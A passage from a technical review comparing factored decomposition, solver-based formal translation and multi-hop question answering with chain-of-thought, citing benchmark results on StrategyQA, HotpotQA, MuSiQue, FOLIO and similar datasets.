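For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two strongest models, the pattern closely resembles the one from 2023. Following a plan in one response did not lower accuracy on average, but using separate calls lowered it by just under 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell most on MuSiQue, the dataset where it scored lowest, from 54.3% to 46.1%.

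Since people had checked the plans, badly written subquestions can't be the whole explanation. A mistaken or ambiguous answer to one subquestion becomes part of the wording of the next, and a model given only that wording is unlikely to detect the problem. The prompts may also have contributed, because the single-response prompt included worked examples.

The smaller models don't show a consistent loss of accuracy. Across the six that are not from OpenAI or Google, the loss ranged from −3.4 points (a gain) for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.6 points for Mistral 7B. Most of these models did much better with either form of decomposition than with the direct prompt, which asked for a one-line answer. Their gains show that working in steps helps, but not how separate calls compare with free-form reasoning. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning set to medium, so its "direct" answers are a better stand-in for chain-of-thought.

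A format that leaves average accuracy unchanged can also introduce errors on individual questions. When GPT-5.1's direct answer disagreed with its answer from the plan, the plan corrected a mistake in 15.3% of cases and introduced one in 17.6%. In the remaining 67.1%, both answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, directly gave the correct birth date of the artist who painted the cover of "The Savage Frontier". When it followed the plan, it named the wrong artist and gave that person's birth date. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that some correct direct answers come from shortcuts, so the model may not know the intermediate facts that the plan requires.

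All six datasets test factual knowledge, so the study can't show whether newer models still lose accuracy on questions like those in StrategyQA or OpenBookQA.

### Better subquestions without extra training

In DeFT-RAG, Kang and Li try to prevent bad subquestions by having the model write them one at a time, after seeing the earlier answers, so it can use real names. A system that plans all its subquestions in advance has to refer to people and places it hasn't identified yet. One such system, given a question about the city where "the performer" of an album formed a band, searched for the city before identifying the performer.

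DeFT-RAG also deals with repeated subquestions. A program compares each new subquestion with the earlier ones and prompts for another if the wording matches. It also keeps a list of unanswered subquestions and shows it to the model. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.6, the system was more accurate than thirteen others on three multi-hop datasets, including HotpotQA. All of these tests used document search, though, and they don't separate the effect of better subquestions from that of better search.

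Kang and Li also show that keeping everything in one context can cause errors. In their example, a system called IRCoT collected all the passages it needed in one long prompt and correctly stated that a band was based in Toronto, but then answered with a bus terminal in Philadelphia. A short, isolated subquestion gives the model less text to keep track of, which may partly offset the harm from missing context.

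AI agents face the same trade-off on longer tasks. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two coding tools, can give part of a job to a "subagent" that works in its own context. This keeps each context shorter, but *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the subagent can't see the main context, so the main agent has to pass on everything the subagent needs.

### Training models to decompose

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used only prompting and suggested that training a model to answer through decomposition might reduce the loss of accuracy. Later work supports this for mathematics, although the clearest gains come from a design that does not separate the contexts.

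In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to divide competition problems into subproblems and solve them in order, with the original problem still in context. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 40.2% with decomposition and 42.7% with chain-of-thought. After training, it averaged 46.1% with decomposition, while a model with comparable training in chain-of-thought scored 37.5%.

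That 8.6-point lead is partly because chain-of-thought training made the model worse. Decomposition beat the original model's chain-of-thought score by 3.4 points. In a longer training run on harder problems, decomposition led by only 1.4 points, at 51.3% against 49.9%. Liang and colleagues had to require at least three subproblems per problem. Without this rule, the model stopped writing useful subproblems and went back to solving problems directly.

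Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a model to answer subquestions in isolated contexts. One copy of the model, the organizer, keeps the original problem and sends subquestions to other copies, the workers. Each worker receives only general instructions and its subquestion. The model solved 3.6% of problems from AMC-23, a mathematics competition, after learning the format but before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning it solved 73.3%, compared with 67.0% for a model trained to reason in one sequence and 72.8% for a majority vote over four such attempts.

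The training rewards correct final answers, proper formatting and running several workers at once. It doesn't directly reward self-contained subquestions, but a worker that receives an unclear subquestion is less likely to return a useful answer, so the reward for correct final answers should indirectly favour clear subquestions.

These results show that answering subquestions in isolation need not lower accuracy when a model has been trained to work that way. They may not hold for commonsense questions. Chi and colleagues tested mathematics and number puzzles, where a subquestion can often state all the relevant conditions in a line or two. Their organizer also continues to reason about the full problem while the workers run, whereas in the 2023 design the model answers every subquestion without access to the original question.

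## Formal translation: turning a question into a program for a solver

Formal translation doesn't make the model answer subquestions in isolation, as factored decomposition does. But the solver can't correct a fact or rule that the model got wrong when writing the program.

### A question as a Datalog program

Lyu and colleagues call their version Faithful CoT. For StrategyQA, the prompt has six worked examples, one of which asks whether a pear would sink in water. The example starts with two subquestions in English, about the density of a pear and the density of water. It answers them from general knowledge, at about 0.6 and 1 gram per cubic centimetre, then restates both answers as Datalog facts and adds a rule for when the answer is "yes". For a new question, the model has to write all of this itself. Without its declarations, and with shorter variable names, the pear program is:

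```
Has_density("pear", 0.6).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("pear", d1), Has_density("water", d2), d1 > d2.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and", so the answer is "yes" if the pear's density is greater than the water's. The Datalog interpreter looks up the two densities. Because 0.6 is not greater than 1, it cannot derive "Answer", and the result is "no".

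The model identifies density as the relevant property, supplies both densities and writes the rule that a denser object sinks. The solver then matches names and compares two numbers. It cannot check whether 0.6 is correct or whether density is the right property to compare. It also treats a missing fact as false, so if the model wrote "pears" in the first line and "pear" in the last, the solver would find no matching density and the result would still be "no".

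The solver contributes more on other tasks. For maths problems, the model writes a Python program and the solver does the arithmetic. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and had the model write the final answer itself, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5%.

### Results on ten datasets

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. With one output per question, Faithful CoT beat chain-of-thought on nine of ten datasets and lost on StrategyQA. The table shows five of these datasets. In Date Understanding, the model has to work out a date from a short description. In CLUTRR, it has to work out how two people in a story are related, and in Sports Understanding, it has to judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

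| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Faithful CoT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.3% | 72.3% | −9.0 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | −21.7 |
| CLUTRR | 48.5% | 58.9% | −10.4 |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6% | 99.1% | −0.5 |
| StrategyQA | 72.5% | 63.0% | 9.5 |
| StrategyQA, majority vote over 40 outputs | 79.8% | 65.2% | 14.6 |

On StrategyQA, least-to-most prompting, which breaks a question into simpler ones in English without any code, scored 72.2%, almost the same as chain-of-thought, while direct answering scored 63.9%. Breaking up the question therefore did little harm, but adding a program and a solver removed the accuracy gain from reasoning. With 2,290 questions, the standard error of the 9.5-point gap is about 1.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

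Majority voting widened the gap on StrategyQA, where it raised chain-of-thought accuracy by 7.3 points but Faithful CoT accuracy by only 2.2. On GSM8K, it raised Faithful CoT accuracy by 7.7 points. Voting mainly corrects errors that vary between samples, so Faithful CoT's small gain on StrategyQA suggests that Codex often failed on the same questions each time.

### What went wrong on StrategyQA

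Lyu and colleagues examined 70 StrategyQA questions that chain-of-thought had answered correctly and Faithful CoT had not.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Datalog | 29% | The program declares the same relation twice |
| Endless subquestions | 24% | See below |
| Irrelevant subquestion | 17% | To decide if a vegan's toast would have margarine, the model asks how vegans differ from vegetarians |
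| Wrong knowledge | 10% | The model gives "Yootó" as another name for Albuquerque, when it is a name for Santa Fe |
| Faulty reasoning | 10% | The model decides that solo pianists require a conductor only if a solo pianist is not a conductor |
| Reversed rule for the answer | 6% | The model writes a rule for "no" where the program needs one for "yes" |
| Fact wrongly coded | 3% | The program records two different television series as the same one |
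| Unknown | 1% | The program should have output "true" but didn't |

In one case of endless subquestions, the model was given the question of whether potatoes are native to Europe. It correctly placed potatoes in the Andes and the Andes in South America, but then kept generating subquestions about what each place was part of, going past the Universe and the Multiverse to the "Omniverse" and the "Hyperverse". It had generated 40 subquestions when it reached the length limit.

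About 38% of the failures came from how the program expressed the facts or the answer, including invalid Datalog, reversed rules and wrongly coded facts. Another 37% came from irrelevant subquestions, wrong knowledge or faulty reasoning, which writing perfect Datalog would not directly fix.

### Was Datalog the problem?

Lyu and colleagues' main explanation is that Codex had seen little Datalog in training. They think this caused the syntax errors, and that Datalog in the prompt also made Codex worse at writing the English parts. The endless subquestions fit this explanation, since they were much less common when the prompt contained subquestions but no code.

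Later work offers some evidence that the choice of formal language matters. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) tests this by changing only the language in the pipeline. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, cite evidence that models write first-order logic more reliably than some logic-programming languages. First-order logic is a standard notation built from statements such as "x is a student" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

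Codex's limited skill is probably not the whole problem, because accuracy on StrategyQA fell when Lyu and colleagues later replaced Codex with GPT-4, a stronger model. They reported on the blog DebugML that Date Understanding rose from 81.6% to 95.8% and GSM8K from 72.2% to 95.0%, but StrategyQA fell from 63.0% to 54.0%. With ChatGPT, StrategyQA fell to 51.5%, slightly below the roughly 53% that always answering "no" would score.

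These results don't rule out the Datalog explanation, because the Date Understanding and GSM8K programs are in Python, which is far more common. GPT-4 may also have seen too little Datalog. CLUTRR is better evidence against the explanation, because its programs use a notation that the researchers made up. Codex had presumably never seen this notation in training, yet Faithful CoT beat chain-of-thought on CLUTRR by 10.4 points. However, the notation is simpler than Datalog, so unfamiliarity could still matter for more complicated programs.

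Their second explanation is that many StrategyQA questions involve little deduction and are hard because of the knowledge they require. This would explain why the solver doesn't help, but not why accuracy falls below that of chain-of-thought, which needs the same knowledge. It also doesn't explain the drop with GPT-4, which probably knew more facts than Codex.

Sports Understanding suggests a more specific version of this explanation. Its questions also depend on knowledge, but Faithful CoT answered 99.1% of them correctly. The same plan works for every question: identify the athlete's sport, identify the action's sport, and check whether they match, whereas almost every StrategyQA question needs a new plan. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes having the facts that a StrategyQA question needs from selecting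 the relevant ones. Faithful CoT also requires the model to turn its plan into a complete rule, including any background rule that people normally leave unstated.

None of this proves which cause matters most. A good test would be to run the same StrategyQA questions with the same model in both Python and Datalog and report how many programs ran in each.

### Correct answers from incorrect reasoning

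A flawed program can still produce a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues asked paid raters to check reasoning that had led Codex to a correct answer. The raters judged it fully correct in 66.7% of StrategyQA cases, compared with 87.9% for Date Understanding and 100% for Sports Understanding. They found a mistake in the English part in 30.3% of the StrategyQA cases and a mistake in the code in only 3.0%.

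One question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The program correctly output "true", but one of its subquestions was which countries are in Pakistan, and the answer was Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. On yes/no questions, faulty reasoning can easily produce the correct answer by luck.

If two-thirds is typical, about 42% of all the StrategyQA questions got both a correct answer and fully correct reasoning. This estimate is rough because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 StrategyQA cases, and the raters agreed with each other less on StrategyQA than on any other task. The survey platform also couldn't select people who knew Datalog, so the researchers recruited people who knew Scala instead.

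### Proof of Thought

*Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) tried StrategyQA with a different formal language and a stronger solver. The model writes a structured program that lists the kinds of things involved, the known facts, any general rules and a condition to check. An interpreter converts this into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Z3 tests the condition. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and gets up to two more attempts.

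One question was whether Javier Sotomayor, a high jumper, could jump over the head of an average giraffe. The model supplied 2.45 metres for his jump, 5.5 metres for the giraffe, and the condition that the jump must be at least as high as the giraffe. As with the pear, the solver only had to compare two numbers. Z3 found that the condition could not be true, so the answer was "no".

Ganguly and colleagues tested 1,000 StrategyQA questions. For 176 of them, the model never produced a program that ran. Among the other 824, the system answered "yes" to 91.4% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but also to 54.0% of those whose correct answer was "no". Together with the reported precision of 58.2%, which is the share of "yes" answers that were correct, these rates imply the following counts:

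| | System answered "yes" | System answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is "yes" | 340 | 32 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 244 | 208 |

The system was therefore correct on 548 of the 824 questions, or 66.5%. If failed programs count as wrong, it was correct on 54.8% of the full 1,000. Guessing on the failures would raise this to about 64%.

The 244 false positives probably come in part from how Z3 handles missing facts. Z3 looks for any way to make the condition true without contradicting the facts in the program. If the model left out the giraffe's height, Z3 could assign any height, including one that Sotomayor could clear, and answer "yes". The same omission in a Datalog program would produce a "no". Both solvers follow their rules correctly, but the answer depends on how they handle missing facts, not on the giraffe's actual height.

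Ganguly and colleagues have no chain-of-thought score for the same StrategyQA sample, but they do compare the methods on another task, using 103 photos of people in dangerous situations, mostly at work. Chain-of-thought with GPT-4 identified the hazard in 99.0% of the photos and Proof of Thought in 81.6%. All of the Proof of Thought programs ran, so the 17-point gap must come from what they contained, such as the facts and safety rules the model included. The test is limited because every photo shows a hazard, so a system that always answered "hazard" would score 100%.

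### How reliable is translation now?

Programs that don't run have become less of a problem. Wang and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on logic puzzles. Models with up to 4 billion parameters often wrote invalid formulas, while most of those with 14 to 32 billion wrote valid ones. The larger models' remaining errors were mainly in meaning. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the problem in English instead of translating it.

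Syntax errors are also easier to repair than errors of meaning. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a system in which a model has up to five rounds to fix problems, such as missing brackets, that the theorem prover's output identifies. A valid formula with the wrong meaning may produce no error message. This is why, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains, researchers usually report both the share of programs that run and the accuracy of those that do. For Proof of Thought, these are 82.4% and 66.5%.

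Checking that a translation preserves the question's meaning takes much more work. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems with answers computed by running programs, used independent translations by two models, several audits and expert review. The paper still warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way.

Estimates of how often models get the meaning right vary a lot. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers still lack a unified definition of the task. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that put GPT-4's accuracy at roughly 52% and 80%, using different datasets and scoring methods.

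Brunello and colleagues divide translation into two steps. The first is to choose a vocabulary, such as a predicate for "is a cat" and a name for Tom. The second is to write a formula with that vocabulary. They tested only the second step and used the solver Z3 to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated 94% of 159 sentences from logic exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a collection of short reasoning problems written by experts.

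The FOLIO score is probably too low because some of the reference formulas are wrong. The researchers looked at 302 sentences for which every attempt by o3-mini and GPT-4o mini had been marked wrong, and found mistakes in 93 of the reference formulas. For example, FOLIO translates "Some musicians love music" as "there is something that loves music if it is a musician". This is true whenever there is anything that isn't a musician, such as a chair. If o3-mini's formulas were correct in all 93 cases, its score would be about 86%.

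A model that translates 94% of sentences correctly can still fail on many problems, because a solver may need several correct formulas to reach the answer. If errors were independent, it would translate every sentence of a five-sentence problem correctly only 73% of the time. StrategyQA is harder still, because the model has to choose the vocabulary and come up with the sentences to translate.

### Sensitivity to wording

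Most logic benchmarks use the same word for the same thing throughout a problem, which makes translation easier than it would be with ordinary prose. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, rewrote existing problems with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. Human and model reviewers gave the new versions average scores above 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and logic. Accuracy still fell sharply:

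| Dataset, with GPT-4 as translator | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with a symbol table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% |
| ProofWriter, with the solver Prover9 | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% |
| LogicalDeduction | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% |

The main cause is what Li and colleagues call symbol drift. If a person is "a student" in one sentence and "the pupil" in another, the model may create two unrelated predicates. A reader knows that both words refer to the same person, but the solver doesn't connect the predicates unless the program includes a rule linking them. On most of the datasets, the new errors were logic errors in programs that still ran, so a syntax check would not have caught them.

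In a smaller test, the researchers changed each problem in only one or two places. Replacing a name or noun with a pronoun or an indirect description lowered accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average. Synonyms lowered it by about 22 points, and changes in sentence structure by about 11.

Telling the model to use consistent symbols, with examples, made no significant difference. Having it keep a table of expressions and symbols as it translated recovered most of the lost accuracy on three of the four datasets, as the last column shows. When a new expression appears, the model checks whether the table already has a symbol for that concept and, if so, reuses it.

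These experiments only test translation under different wordings, so they don't measure the gap with chain-of-thought, which might also lose accuracy on the rewritten problems. But chain-of-thought has an advantage because the model can recognise a synonym at any point in its reasoning, while a translator has to choose its symbols before the solver starts.

### Where solvers still win

Solvers have lost most of their lead over chain-of-thought on standard logic benchmarks. In 2023, *Logic-LM* with GPT-4 beat chain-of-thought by about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on those two datasets and PrOntoQA. They gave each method one attempt per question and guessed at random if a program failed to run. For each model, the two methods differed by less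 than 1 point on average. The solver scored slightly higher on ProofWriter and slightly lower on LogicalDeduction, and both methods scored 100% on PrOntoQA.

On longer deductions, however, the solver was more accurate than chain-of-thought. Wang and colleagues generated problems that need between 1 and 17 steps. The two methods were about equally accurate up to 5 steps, at over 90%. The solver led by 5 percentage points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 at 10 to 13 steps, and 14 at 14 to 17 steps. Its accuracy at 14 to 17 steps was 76.7% of its accuracy at 1 or 2 steps, compared with 62.2% for chain-of-thought.

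Both methods got worse, but for different reasons. In chain-of-thought, the model drew wrong inferences or misread the premises, and sometimes contradicted itself. With a solver, the deduction stayed reliable, but longer problems gave the model more chances to define a predicate inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing. The solver pipeline also lost less accuracy as the researchers made irrelevant rules and facts more common, falling from 86.7% to 83.7%, while chain-of-thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0%.

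The setup could favour either side. The solver pipeline's prompt had three worked examples while the chain-of-thought prompt had none, but the researchers discarded problems when a language model's direct answer disagreed with the known answer, which probably removed some of the questions that are hardest for free-form reasoning. All four models in the benchmark comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may be able to reason through more steps before a solver becomes useful.

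Wang and colleagues used only clearly worded problems with explicit premises, and excluded borderline words and conclusions that were only probable. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) similarly limits its claims to problems whose relevant constraints can be written out explicitly. StrategyQA leaves its premises unstated, and its questions average about three steps. At that length, the solver gave no advantage even on problems that stated all the necessary information.

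## Multi-hop reading: how errors and lost context build up across steps

Multi-hop questions draw on facts from several passages, and each lookup is called a "hop." Even when a question needs only two or three steps, small errors add up, and the pipeline also has to carry the right information from each step to the next.

### What each step has to pass on

In a bridge question, the model needs the answer to the first subquestion before it can ask the second. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The model must first find which company made this roller coaster (Mack Rides), then which country that company comes from (Germany). The pipeline has to pass on the name "Mack Rides" because the original question doesn't identify the company.

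If the first step wrongly named Bolliger & Mabillard, a Swiss maker of roller coasters, the second step would answer "Switzerland", which is correct for that company. Selection-inference can still go back to the original facts after a useless inference, but here the wrong name has replaced the right one. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a system that gives each subquestion to a separate agent, acknowledges that once an agent commits to a wrong answer, every agent that depends on it inherits the mistake and can't revise it.

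A comparison question names both of the things it asks about, so its parts are independent. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA: "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The model can look up the two birth years, 1859 and 1933, in separate contexts and in either order. Only the final step needs both years, matched to the names, and the fact that the question asks for the earlier one. Because the years are 74 apart, either one could be wrong by decades without changing the answer.

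Some questions combine the two forms. 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset based on Wikipedia, includes what *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) calls bridge-comparison questions. For example, to answer which of two films had the older director, the model has to identify both directors and then compare their ages.

*Dep-Search* (2026) offers some evidence that marking the dependencies between subquestions improves multi-hop question answering. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 38.2 on HotpotQA and 39.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it processed subquestions without marked dependencies, and 42.8 and 43.5 with them. The second version also let the model choose the number of steps, so the dependencies may not account for the whole gain.

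### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of n steps is correct with probability p, and the answer is correct only if every step is. Then

P(all steps correct) = pⁿ

A three-step pipeline whose steps are each 95% accurate gets about one question in seven wrong, because 0.95³ = 0.857.

Now suppose the model later notices and repairs half of its errors. Each step then leaves an unrepaired error only 2.5% of the time, which gives

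0.975³ = 0.927

The two systems differ by 7 points even though their individual steps are equally accurate. Free-form reasoning has more opportunities for repair because the question and all the earlier work stay in context. The 7-point gap depends on something checking the last step too. If the model can repair only the first two steps, its overall accuracy is 0.975² × 0.95 = 0.903.

Yes/no questions hide much of this damage. If a broken chain still leads to the right answer half the time, accuracy is

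pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)/2 = (1 + pⁿ)/2

This raises 0.857 to 0.929 and 0.927 to 0.963, which halves the gap from 7 points to 3.5. By the same calculation, the 4.3-point gap that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured on yes/no HotpotQA questions would mean that factored decomposition broke the reasoning chain on about 8.6% more of the questions.

"Half the time" is only a rough guide, though. If a model is asked whether two bands come from the same country and gets one country wrong, the two countries it compares will usually differ, so it will usually answer "no". That answer is correct, by luck, only if the bands really do come from different countries.

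### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally accurate, that errors are never corrected and that only one path leads to the answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses similar assumptions to estimate how long a task a model can complete, but finds that real models' accuracy isn't constant and that they may correct their own mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also objects that models routinely revise earlier interpretations as they write.

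Errors also tend to come in runs. In an experiment in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of those that followed an error. This clustering leaves more chains free of errors, but the effect is small over three steps. At these rates, about 90.8% of chains would have no errors, compared with 90.5% if the same number of errors fell independently.

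Dependence between errors can also change accuracy only within limits. If each of three steps is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is at least 5% and at most 15%, the sum of the three rates. Between 85% and 95% of chains must therefore be fully correct. If the errors are independent, the figure is 85.7%, which is close to the worst case.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, use the upper limit to derive a condition under which answering through subquestions is certain to beat answering directly:

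P(any subanswer is wrong) + P(correct subanswers combine wrongly) < P(direct answer is wrong)

The condition doesn't require independence. It is sufficient but not necessary, so decomposition can also win without meeting it.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the formula on 967 four-step questions. One question is which party in the home country of the author of "Candida" was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The model has to identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then work out the number of years (35) from a small counting problem, and choose Fine Gael from four options. The researchers tested the models on each step, with earlier answers filled in, and on the whole question. The table shows results with chain-of-thought. Both "product" columns multiply the four step accuracies, and the second also assumes that a chain with an error leads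 to the right option a quarter of the time.

| Model | Steps 1 to 4 | Product | Product with lucky guesses | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7%, 79.6% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6%, 95.9%, 93.4%, 80.1% | 67.1% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4%, 96.3%, 91.7%, 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

All three real scores fall between the two estimates, so the formula works reasonably well here if it allows for luck. Equal accuracy at every step is a poor assumption, since the last step is much harder than the others.

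Wrong answers caused fewer errors in later steps than the formula suggests. Without chain-of-thought, the models' step accuracies imply at least one earlier error on roughly a third of the questions. Yet the models got the last step wrong only 4.7 points more often when they relied on their own earlier answers (33.0%) than when they received the correct ones. The answer options probably helped, because a model with the wrong year can still pick the most plausible party.

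### Where decomposition wins

Decomposition is most useful when the model has to search for its facts. In the system built by Khot and colleagues, one module writes a subquestion, a search program looks for relevant paragraphs, and another module answers from them. The first module uses that answer to write the next subquestion. Finally, a model receives the original question and the paragraphs from every search. The baseline uses the same model but searches only once, with the original question.

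On 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue (which has chains of two to four hops), separate searches beat the single search in every case except Codex on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal.

The likely reason is that a search for the country where Lost Gravity was made may not find the page about Mack Rides, which the question doesn't mention. Min and colleagues found this problem with a small reading model on HotpotQA. The model scored 39.1 F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) when given 500 paragraphs retrieved using the original question. Adding the two paragraphs it needed raised the score to 53.1.

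This is evidence for splitting up the search but not for hiding the original question, because the final model in Khot and colleagues' system is given that question and all the paragraphs, so it can override a bad subanswer.

They also compared decomposition with chain-of-thought on a reading task that needed no search. The texts contained invented facts about people, films and awards, and a typical question was which awards had gone to films produced by people born in 1910. With the same GPT-3 model, decomposition did better in every version they tried. Each fact was a complete sentence that meant the same thing on its own, so answering subquestions separately lost no context. Separate prompts also left room for more worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

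Results from newer search systems suggest that decomposition matters most on long chains. With GPT-4o mini, Kang and Li's system scored 62.9% on MuSiQue, 5.2 points above Hi-Q, the next best. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.6, the two were practically tied, at 87.1% and 86.4%.

The quality of the decomposition also makes a large difference. *Hi-Q* (2026) compares methods on MuSiQue, all using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same search program. Hi-Q scored 29.3 for recovering the correct answer, while two older decomposition methods, Self-Ask and least-to-most prompting, scored 15.6 and 13.4. Generating several decompositions and taking a vote helped only modestly. *Hi-Q* interprets this to mean that early decomposition errors rarely survive to the final answer, but voting also can't help when all the decompositions share a mistake. *PRISM* (2025) provides more direct evidence from an inspection of 100 failures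 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which traced only 8% to bad subquestions.

Many apparent gains from decomposition are measured against direct answers, which are easier to beat than chain-of-thought. Shin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models the MuSiQue passages and found that answers built from subquestions were more accurate than direct ones. Training the same models on those answers also worked much better than training on direct answers. But the direct method answered in one step, so this doesn't show that decomposition beats chain-of-thought. Gu and colleagues found that even when models could answer every hop, they got the whole question right only about 60% of the time when answering directly, and chain-of-thought added 21.9 points.

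Decomposition can also be used to check a direct answer, so that the final answer doesn't depend on the isolated chain. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, had twelve models answer questions both directly and in two steps. On each of four datasets, including StrategyQA, the models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Madhwal and colleagues used the same idea to have a model say "I don't know" when its answers conflict.

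### Questions that need only one hop

A question that seems to need two hops may need only one. Min and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was created to protect. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects bonobos, then that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph without looking up the reserve.

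To test how often one hop is enough to answer a question, researchers trained a model that read each paragraph separately and could not combine them. It scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA, close to the best systems of the time, which scored just under 70. People could often answer with one hop too. On 200 bridge questions, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs removed.

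The researchers then classified 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Two hops | 27% |
| One hop, because the other paragraphs offer no plausible alternative | 35% |
| One hop, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One hop, because a single sentence contains everything | 8% |
| Excluded for a wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% |

These shortcuts favour free-form reasoning. A model that sees the whole question and all the paragraphs can skip the first hop, but a pipeline that has already split the question must answer that hop and risk an error. If every lookup is 95% accurate, a two-step pipeline scores 0.95² = 90.3%. Free-form reasoning that takes every available shortcut, in the proportions above, scores about 93.7%, which is 3.4 points higher even though both methods are equally able to combine facts.

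Newer language models probably use fewer shortcuts than older ones. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 10% of HotpotQA questions correctly without getting both subquestions right, compared with nearly 50% for older models trained on the task. But Llama 2 still did fairly well without the paragraph that linked the two facts.

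Comparison questions offer fewer shortcuts. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on those that clearly needed both facts, such as the one about Conan Doyle and Lively. Yes/no HotpotQA questions are comparisons, so one-hop shortcuts are unlikely to explain much of the loss on them.

Longer chains and harder facts are a more likely explanation than shortcuts for the accuracy lost to separate calls. MuSiQue's designers tried to prevent shortcuts, so if shortcuts were the main cause, the loss should be smaller there than on HotpotQA. Madhwal and colleagues mostly found the opposite. GPT-5.1 lost 8.2 points on MuSiQue but only 1.8 on HotpotQA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.0 on MuSiQue and 4.2 on HotpotQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, losing slightly less on MuSiQue.

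### Encyclopedia passages and stories

The statement that Mack Rides is a German company means the same thing wherever it appears, but the significance of a passage in a story can depend on something the reader learned much earlier. For example, a scene in which the title character of *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) orders a cheeseburger makes sense by itself, and only someone who remembers that she is a vegetarian will find it odd. The paper cites research showing that people notice such contradictions immediately because they keep a mental model of the whole story as they read. A pipeline that only retrieves what Mary ordered will get a correct answer but miss the contradiction.

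Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a way to describe this loss. Their system splits a long text into parts, has a "worker" model take notes on each, and combines the notes. The share of the ideal score that it keeps is a product:

share kept = share after splitting × share after combining × share after worker errors

The first factor is the best possible score from perfect notes, as a fraction of the ideal score. If it is 0.8, better workers can't raise the result above 80% of the ideal. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect".

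Passing on the right notes can sometimes prevent this loss of context. Suppose two workers split a list to find its second-smallest number, and one gets 3, 9, 12 while the other gets 5, 7, 20. The correct answer, 5, is lost if each worker returns only its own second-smallest number, but kept if each returns its two smallest. With a novel, it is much harder to know in advance what to keep, because a minor detail in chapter 2 may explain something in chapter 30.

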